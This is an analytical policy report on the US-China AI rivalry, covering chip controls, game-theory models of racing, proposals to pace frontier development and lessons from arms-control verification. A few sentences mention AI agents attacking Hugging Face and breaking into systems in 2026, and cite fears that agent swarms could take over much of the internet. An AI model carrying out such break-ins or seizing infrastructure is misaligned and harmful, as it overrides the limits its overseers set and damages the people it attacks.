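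The limits on researchers are more suggestive of a race. Amadori and colleagues also cite reports from 2025 that the authorities had warned leading AI figures not to visit the United States, in case someone there pressed them for secrets or detained them as bargaining chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began investigating whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, broke China's rules on exporting technology. Beijing evidently wants to protect its AI expertise. That would make sense if China were racing to AGI, but also if it feared a repeat of 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request.

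Official language has shifted a little as well. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer thinks the cautious wording shows that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular method. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small enough to worry Americans. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But a small gap is stronger evidence of China's ability than of its aims. A company that only wants to sell a good assistant also tries to keep up, and following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic about a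 new Sputnik in January 2025, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis that found simple trends in computing power could have predicted its performance.

Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in June that the world has two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. That is true if "race" includes the contests over chips and weapons. In October, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The public evidence fits their view better. Some Chinese companies are racing to AGI with too few chips, while their government is pursuing AI adoption and independence from foreign suppliers. The October judgment predates the American chip rule of November 2026 and could go out of date quickly.

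### Russia

Russia is not a serious contender for AGI. Its main language models come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex. The Global AI Index, a ranking by the British news company Tortoise Media, placed Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024, behind India and Brazil. The federal AI programme for 2021 to 2024 had a budget of roughly 30 billion roubles, or about $400 million, which is less than the cost of one of the largest American data centres.

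Chips are Russia's worst problem. Russian chip factories use methods about 20 years old, and in 2022 the Taiwanese company TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian engineers had designed. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that AI chips were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Smugglers bring some in. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped Russia about $300 million worth of advanced servers in a few months.

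The word "race" fits the war in Ukraine better. Both sides jam the radio signals that steer drones, so both have added software that lets a drone keep following its target after it loses the signal. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. It reportedly navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it was working on similar drones.

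This contest has a clear opponent, and a lead of a few months saves soldiers' lives. The software has to fit on a small computer inside a cheap aircraft, so the contest doesn't require a frontier model. The Ukrainians said the V2U drone used an Nvidia module sold for robots, mounted on a Chinese-made computer. American controls on the largest chips do little to stop such a drone.

China makes up for some of Russia's weaknesses. American officials said in 2024 that about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 came from China. Russian companies also build on Chinese models. T-Bank based its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Yandex used Qwen as the starting point for one of its own. Putin has told his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI, and in February 2025 Sberbank announced plans for joint research.

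This help makes Russia a better follower, but China is short of advanced chips itself and has little reason to share them. Russian companies that try to rent chips elsewhere now face the American rule of November 2026, which covers both Russia and China (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Relying on Chinese models would also contradict Putin's objection to models trained on foreign values. Cooperation is a greater concern in military AI, because a Chinese advance could reach Russian forces without any Russian breakthrough.

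### How chips became a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, a rival feels threatened and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips meet the second condition, because the same processor can train a medical model, a weapon or an early AGI. People who expect AGI to be decisive think the first condition holds too.

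The contest over chips has gone roughly like this:

1. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, saying that China's armed forces would use them.
2. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and bought weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the rules. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, and in 2024 the government set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan.
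3. Washington restricted the weaker versions in October 2023, and more chip-making equipment and memory in December 2024.
4. China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons, and in 2025 it restricted rare earths.
5. The two governments agreed a truce in late 2025. Washington held off on new technology controls while China let critical minerals flow, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).
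6. Chinese developers rented advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop them.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

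Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a certain amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

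12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is a small amount for a leading developer. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. It would have taken about five months on 760 of them. The rule also covers chips already installed, so a Malaysian data centre will need permission to take on a large Chinese customer next year. Sellers now also need licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-owned buyers.

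The next day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security and holding back Chinese industry (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6% at one point, while shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9%. Investors were betting that the rule would send Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers, a shift that would sustain a security dilemma.

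Xi had not retaliated by the time he met Trump in Shenzhen two days later, and he seemed to prefer friendly relations with the president to a new trade fight (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). But China's suspension of its mineral ban was due to expire at the end of November, and the trade truce in January.

The security dilemma only partly explains the November rule, because the United States also had its own political reasons for it. Democrats had accused the Commerce Department of letting chips reach China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council took over the drafting. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the best-known opponent of controls, had just resigned. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a Shanghai professor, attributes the rule partly to "departmental power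 struggles". The same rule also scrapped a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)), which is odd if the United States is racing to AGI. But whatever the reasons for the rule, officials in Beijing have to plan around the chips they can no longer get.

Supporters of controls can accept all this and still favour them, since making China more determined may not matter much if the controls slow it enough. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, cited a complaint by DeepSeek's chief executive that his company's problem was chip bans, not a lack of money. Supporters may also reject the idea of a dilemma, which assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If China wants to dominate others, American restraint would only help it do so.

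The opposite risk is that a cornered government seeks leverage elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which China might apply pressure in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that the American approach could trigger a conflict. Neither cites a case in which chip controls caused a conflict. In a role-playing exercise described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, a ban on all chip exports to China made an invasion of Taiwan more likely, but only because the moderator decided that it would.

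### How talk of a race could make itself true

Imagine two officials in Beijing. One wants to spend the state's money on AI for factories and hospitals. The other wants a national project to build AGI before the Americans do. American speeches about winning and new controls on chips help the second official make her case. If she prevails and the state starts gathering chips in secret, Americans who said that China was racing will think they were right, and they won't know whether they helped cause it.

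Something similar may have happened already. The American and Chinese governments could each point to the other as the one that started the race. American fears of a Chinese challenge date mainly from the State Council's 2017 AI plan. But two professors who had advised Chinese officials told the *New York Times* that year that China's own "Sputnik moment" had come in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at go. The Obama administration had also published plans for AI a few months before the Chinese one.

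Supporters of racing commonly answer that China would race whatever the United States did, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. If that is true, American restraint would gain nothing and there would be little point in trying diplomacy first. Evidence that China started a state AGI project before the United States began restricting chips would support the claim. So would evidence that China had kept such a project hidden, since a secret project could not have been meant to impress Washington. It would also support the claim if China refused limits on both countries that inspectors could check, or sped up when the United States eased off.

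The United States eased its chip controls in 2025, when it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were urging companies not to buy it, and in November Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. China had also been trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. In 2015 it set a target of meeting 70% of its needs in key components and materials by 2025. China would therefore probably have kept pursuing self-reliance without the controls, although they made it more urgent and gave China good reason to expect to lose its supply again.

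But seeking self-reliance in chips is different from racing to AGI. Nobody has produced public evidence that China had a state project to reach AGI first, before the controls or since. We can still only guess whether China would have raced without them.

### Who promoted the race

The Transformer article's history of the race story draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, including the article's author. The paper traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017.

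That year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. According to the *New Yorker*, which Transformer cites, one official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Military contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In February 2025 a Palantir executive, Shyam Sankar,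 told Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are in an AI arms race". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes him and argues that profit is what really drives the race.

Some of the people who spread the idea of a race had less to gain from it financially. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Officials who had worked at the research centre CSET helped to design the controls of October 2022. CSET had received funding from a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, whose main concern in AI was catastrophic risk, a concern that critics of the race often share. Aschenbrenner published his essays in 2024 and soon started an investment fund, now reportedly worth more than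 $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies.

A country under threat usually spends more and regulates less to protect itself. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of an arms race wins AI companies support from their own government and perhaps from others. Rendall and colleagues see a pattern from earlier rivalries, in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

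These interests do not all favor the same conclusion. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, and it calls the controls "misguided". The Chinese government benefits if foreigners believe it only wants better factories, whether or not that is true. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also supported CSET, as the article discloses.

A person who profits from a claim may still be right about it. In the 1930s British aircraft makers profited from warnings about the German air force, and Germany really was building one. Aschenbrenner may talk about a race because it benefits his fund, or he may invest according to what he believes. A financial interest in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence that others can check. Altman's 2017 claim fails that test because no Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI has come to light, not because OpenAI wanted the money.

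## Whether racing is unavoidable

China may not be racing to AGI yet, but rivalry can draw a government into a race it did not plan. Many supporters of racing think this is bound to happen, because neither Washington nor Beijing can risk holding back while the other might be racing.

### Why holding back might be futile

Each government has to choose without knowing what the other will do. Racing is better for Washington either way, because it can win if Beijing holds back, and if Beijing races, it has to race too or face a rival with a decisive advantage. Officials in Beijing can reason about Washington in the same way. A government that held back anyway would only let the one less worried about the dangers take the lead and win.

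Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would prefer neither racing to both racing, yet whatever the other does, each does better by racing. By this argument, two governments would race even if neither was greedy or reckless and both understood every danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applies the same game to AI.

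Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this reasoning in numbers, then change the numbers to reflect their objections. The table shows what one country gets from each outcome. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

| Outcome | Supporters' view | Racing is dangerous | Dominance is doubtful | Cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
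| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This country alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, if a country's rival holds back, the country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. They therefore expect both countries to race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

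Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely. This makes the race worse but no easier to avoid, since 1 is still better than 0. Showing only that a race would be terrible therefore doesn't answer the argument that it is inevitable.

They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to reach AGI might not be able to dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the rival does. That is true, but racing still never does worse than holding back. A country that is certain its rival will hold back gains and loses nothing by racing. But if it has any doubt, it should race, because it would get 1 instead of 0 if the rival raced.

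The dilemma disappears only if racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach this result by raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks from AI and perhaps the risk of war. The game is then an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. A race can still happen, but it would result from a lack of trust.

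Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, uses a similar analogy in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). A crowd stands on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person may run for fear that someone else will, and the ice may break under the whole crowd.

Supporters of racing can dispute the 5, because it includes the benefits of working together on safety, which two countries would not get just by holding back. Someone who expects AGI to bring world domination, and trusts the United States with it, may also think winning alone is worth far more than 3. Tegmark would put winning alone near the bottom of the scale, because he thinks nobody can yet control AGI. Which of the two games people think applies therefore depends on what they believe would happen to the winner.

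All four versions also assume that holding back alone is worse than a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the best response to a rival that races is to hold back. The countries would then be playing chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A race would not be inevitable, but each country would gain by convincing the other that it would never give way. Officials who say "Better dead than Red" would be good at this, and if both sides were equally convincing, they would end up racing.

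### How much trust restraint requires

In an assurance game, a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not calculate how confident it has to be, but their payoffs can be adapted to do so. Suppose mutual restraint pays 3 and a race between both countries pays 1. Racing alone pays *u*, which is less than 3, and holding back alone pays −*x*, where *x* is the harm a country expects from a rival's victory. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

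3*p* − *x*(1 − *p*) > *up* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > (1 + *x*)/(4 − *u* + *x*).

The next table shows the required confidence when the payoff for racing alone is 2 and, for comparison, the result with the payoffs of 5 and 3 from the version in which cooperation is worthwhile.

| Harm from a rival's victory (*x*) | Mutual restraint 3, racing alone 2 | Mutual restraint 5, racing alone 3 |
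|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 82% |

The payoffs are invented, so the percentages are only illustrations. Whatever the exact payoffs, the worse a government thinks a rival's victory would be, the more trust it needs before it can hold back. A government that expected to lose only some trade could hold back if it saw an even chance that its rival would too, while one that expected to end up under a foreign dictatorship might want to be 90% sure. Enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where it makes competitors cut their precautions.

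To avoid a race, both governments must be confident enough at the same time that the other will hold back. If each needs to be 75% sure of this but thinks the chance is only 50%, both will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Differences in values and political systems can also reduce trust between governments while increasing how much they need. An American official who considers the Chinese Communist Party ruthless will fear its victory and doubt its promises. The Party may wonder whether one American president's promise will bind the next.

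There are two ways to make restraint easier in this example. One is to convince governments that racing alone is more dangerous than they thought. If that lowers *u* from 2 to 1 while *x* stays at 8, the required confidence falls from 90% to 82%. The other is to reduce the harm from misjudging the rival. If *x* falls from 8 to 2 while *u* stays at 2, the required confidence falls from 90% to 75%. For example, a country could keep its researchers and data centres ready so that it could catch up if the rival cheated. This would not help much if a lead of a few months were decisive.

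### Changing the payoffs

Governments can make racing less attractive by penalizing it. On the supporters' own numbers, a penalty worth more than 1 would make holding back the better choice against a rival that also held back, and a penalty worth more than 2 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. States usually penalize each other with economic sanctions, but these would have to be severe to outweigh the prospect of world domination.

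Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using mutual sabotage to deter racing by force, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and resorting to missiles only as a last resort. Neither side has to believe in the other's good intentions for the plan to work, which is an advantage when their values differ so much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the plan would make the world safer. They expect it to slow AI development but not stop it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually allow developers to do without enormous data centres. The plan could also become more dangerous over time. If AI companies learned to block sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only way left to enforce it. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

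They cannot tell whether this is worse than a race, which also raises the risk of nuclear war. Deterrence could at least allow time to learn how to control advanced AI, but hostility between the two sides might prevent them from cooperating to use that time well.

### More than one decision

In the games above, each country chooses once. Real governments approve budgets and restrict chips year after year, so a government tempted to race has to consider how its rival will respond next time.

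Suppose two countries with the supporters' payoffs both hold back at first, and each will race for good if the other ever does. Holding back pays 3 in every round. Racing pays 4 once and 2 in each later round. If *d* is the chance that another round will follow, holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the countries can hold back if they will probably face each other in the same situation again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this around 1980 by inviting experts to submit computer programs that played the game against one another many times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever its opponent had done in the previous round. The American and Chinese truce over chips and minerals in late 2025 worked in a similar way, because each side could restore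 its restrictions if the other did.

A race to AGI may have a last round, however, because a winner that gains power over everyone else leaves the loser no chance to retaliate. Repetition therefore gives less protection as AGI gets closer, and the least when a country thinks it is about to win. It also fails if a country can race in secret. A supporter of racing who expects AGI within two years has good reason to doubt that repetition will help. People who expect several powers to remain able to retaliate against one another can be more hopeful.

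### Companies and other countries

Several American companies are competing with each other, and they would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. The two-player game leaves this out because it treats the United States as a single decision-maker. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the companies' hurry on a contest for market share and investors' money. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations change which uses of a technology make money.

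Companies in one country can escape the dilemma more easily than states can, because a law can bind all of them. A developer that wants to spend another month on testing doesn't have to trust its competitors if the law requires them to do the same. Competition law restricts deals between rivals, so the developer may not be able to arrange this with them privately. But Congress could slow the race among American companies if it were willing to.

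Congress would then have to deal with the argument about China. The companies' race affects how Beijing sees the United States. A Chinese official looking at American data centres cannot easily tell whether their owners want to beat China or just each other, and China may respond the same way in either case.

Adding countries makes trust harder. Suppose an American president would hold back only if five other countries did too, and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 75% sure of all five, the president would have to be about 94% sure of each.

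This calculation probably overstates the problem, since few countries could afford to race at the frontier and their decisions affect one another. If the United States and China both held back, followers would have fewer new methods and models to copy. Some other countries could also make racing harder. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

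### Technologies that people left alone

*Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists useful technologies that nobody pursued, including human cloning, geoengineering and genetic modification of people. The list is evidence that rivals don't always build whatever might give them an advantage. American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against a dangerous streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about half a million people a year worldwide. That ban may well have been a mistake, but it shows that a society can give up something valuable when it considers the risk too great.

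Grace finds human genetic modification an especially informative example because it might make a country more competitive, yet governments have mostly not pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Scientists have also paused their own work. In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause was closer to what people now call pacing than to a permanent ban.

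Supporters of racing can fairly say that none of these technologies offered quick power over a rival. A country that modified its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage, and gene splicing in 1974 had no large industry behind it. By contrast, companies already earn billions of dollars from AI, and it has obvious military uses.

Physicists' attempt to withhold research on nuclear fission is a harder test of whether a race can be avoided. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, in case Nazi Germany used it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and German scientists soon alerted their government to the possibility of a weapon. American journals later stopped publishing such research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing,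 concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

States have shown more restraint over weapons than one would expect if racing were unavoidable. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden could probably have built a bomb but gave up the idea. American protection and pressure helped keep the number down, so many of the governments that held back did not decide entirely on their own.

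In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons but secretly expanded its own programme. In the game's terms, the United States held back alone. It was not conquered, partly because its nuclear weapons kept a Soviet lead in biological weapons from being decisive.

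These cases disprove the claim that people always build what they can. They are weaker evidence that the United States and China would hold back from AGI if both thought it would be decisive. It is hard to find two hostile great powers that both gave up a technology each believed would let it dominate the other.

### The dispute over slowing down

By 2026, whether racing is unavoidable had become a practical question. A guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* recalls that a letter about pacing AI development began circulating at the end of July, and employees of the leading AI companies joined its call. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents then brought the issue to a much wider public.

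In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later systems, but he thought an extra year or two to study the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

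Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

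The plan treats the race among American companies as avoidable but accepts much of the argument that a race with China is inevitable. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. He therefore wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling. His company, Anthropic, has said that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

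The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* reports that Trump, who wanted to keep the American lead, rejected the call to slow down and said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that "nothing else would matter" if China got ahead. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A practical objection is that slowing by exactly the size of a lead requires someone to measure it. On ChinaTalk, the AI writer Nathan Lambert doubted that anyone can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

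China's commerce ministry rejected the essay for a different reason, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while using restrictions on chips and models to slow it down. The state-backed *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" and said that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely.

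These critics objected more to the attempt to hold China back than to the idea of slowing AI, so their response does not show whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. China also benefits from describing a safety proposal as a plot, because its companies are behind and would lose ground if chip controls tightened. Still, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as evidence of American policy, which suggests little trust in American restraint.

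The essay's two aims conflict in the assurance game. Chip controls give the United States more time and may reduce the harm it would suffer if it misjudged China, but Beijing sees the same controls as a sign that the United States is not holding back at all. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism using a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader would rather pause, but the laggard sprints to catch up. The article says the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. It faults Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI accidents with Beijing.

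Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities China would lead in and how that lead would turn into military power. A country can have the best model and still lack the factories to build drones. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had one last chance to act.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build and govern it, not on fixed odds. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI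 that is too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei now thinks voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training models whose abilities were too advanced for existing safety measures.

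Anthropic has imposed a shorter wait of 14 days on itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat a short delay as ruinous. The delay is far too short to test the argument about China, because Anthropic expects to stay near the front.

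Amodei calls a pause infeasible, yet says in the same passage that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If he means it, his company is racing by choice. But Anthropic withdrew a similar pledge in February, and its competitors could keep going if it stopped.

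## Agreements between states that do not share values

A law could make every American company wait before training a more powerful model, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. The two governments would have to agree to wait, although each sees the other's political system as a threat. Hostile governments have reached agreements before. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and less than five years later he signed a treaty with its leader to destroy a whole class of missiles.

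An agreement between states that do not share values can work if both want to avoid the same danger, the rule is clear enough for both to recognise a breach, and there is a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.

### Two Cold War treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. American and Soviet missiles in Europe could reach their targets in about ten minutes, which left leaders almost no time to tell an attack from a false alarm. The treaty banned every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so a single missile was enough to prove a violation.

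By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors could also visit listed sites at short notice, and for 13 years each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. The Americans could X-ray part of a missile as it left the factory to tell the two apart without seeing the whole design. If either government cheated, the other could withdraw and deploy its own missiles again.

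The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much weaker. Germs can infect the army that releases them, so states shared some of the danger. But the convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

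The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to show him otherwise.

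In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government was mostly keeping the missile treaty and breaking the biological weapons treaty. Its values were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Inspections, which only the missile treaty provided for, probably explain much of it, though Gorbachev also wanted to save money on missiles. The missile treaty eventually failed as well. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

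### What an AI agreement could limit

Loss of control could be the common danger. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made the danger easier to imagine. But a government that thinks only its rival is building such AI may expect the rival to stop on its own. A May 2026 article in the Los Angeles Times suggests that China could argue in talks that American companies are the ones pushing the world towards the danger.

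A clear rule for AI is harder to write. A ban on "dangerous AI" would be as vague as the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments could instead cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model. California's 2025 AI law uses the same measure to decide which models it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, however. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take an eighth as many in two years. Governments would have to keep agreeing to lower the cap.

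Each side could threaten to punish cheating by resuming its own training or cutting off the other's supply of chips. This works only if it discovers the cheating soon enough. The United States could wait years to respond to a banned missile because one missile was not decisive. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, inspectors would have to discover a forbidden training run before it finished.

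### What inspectors could check

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so doing 10²⁶ calculations in that time takes about

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

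| What to check | How | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, counts on site and checks of each chip's location | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use and heat | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing |
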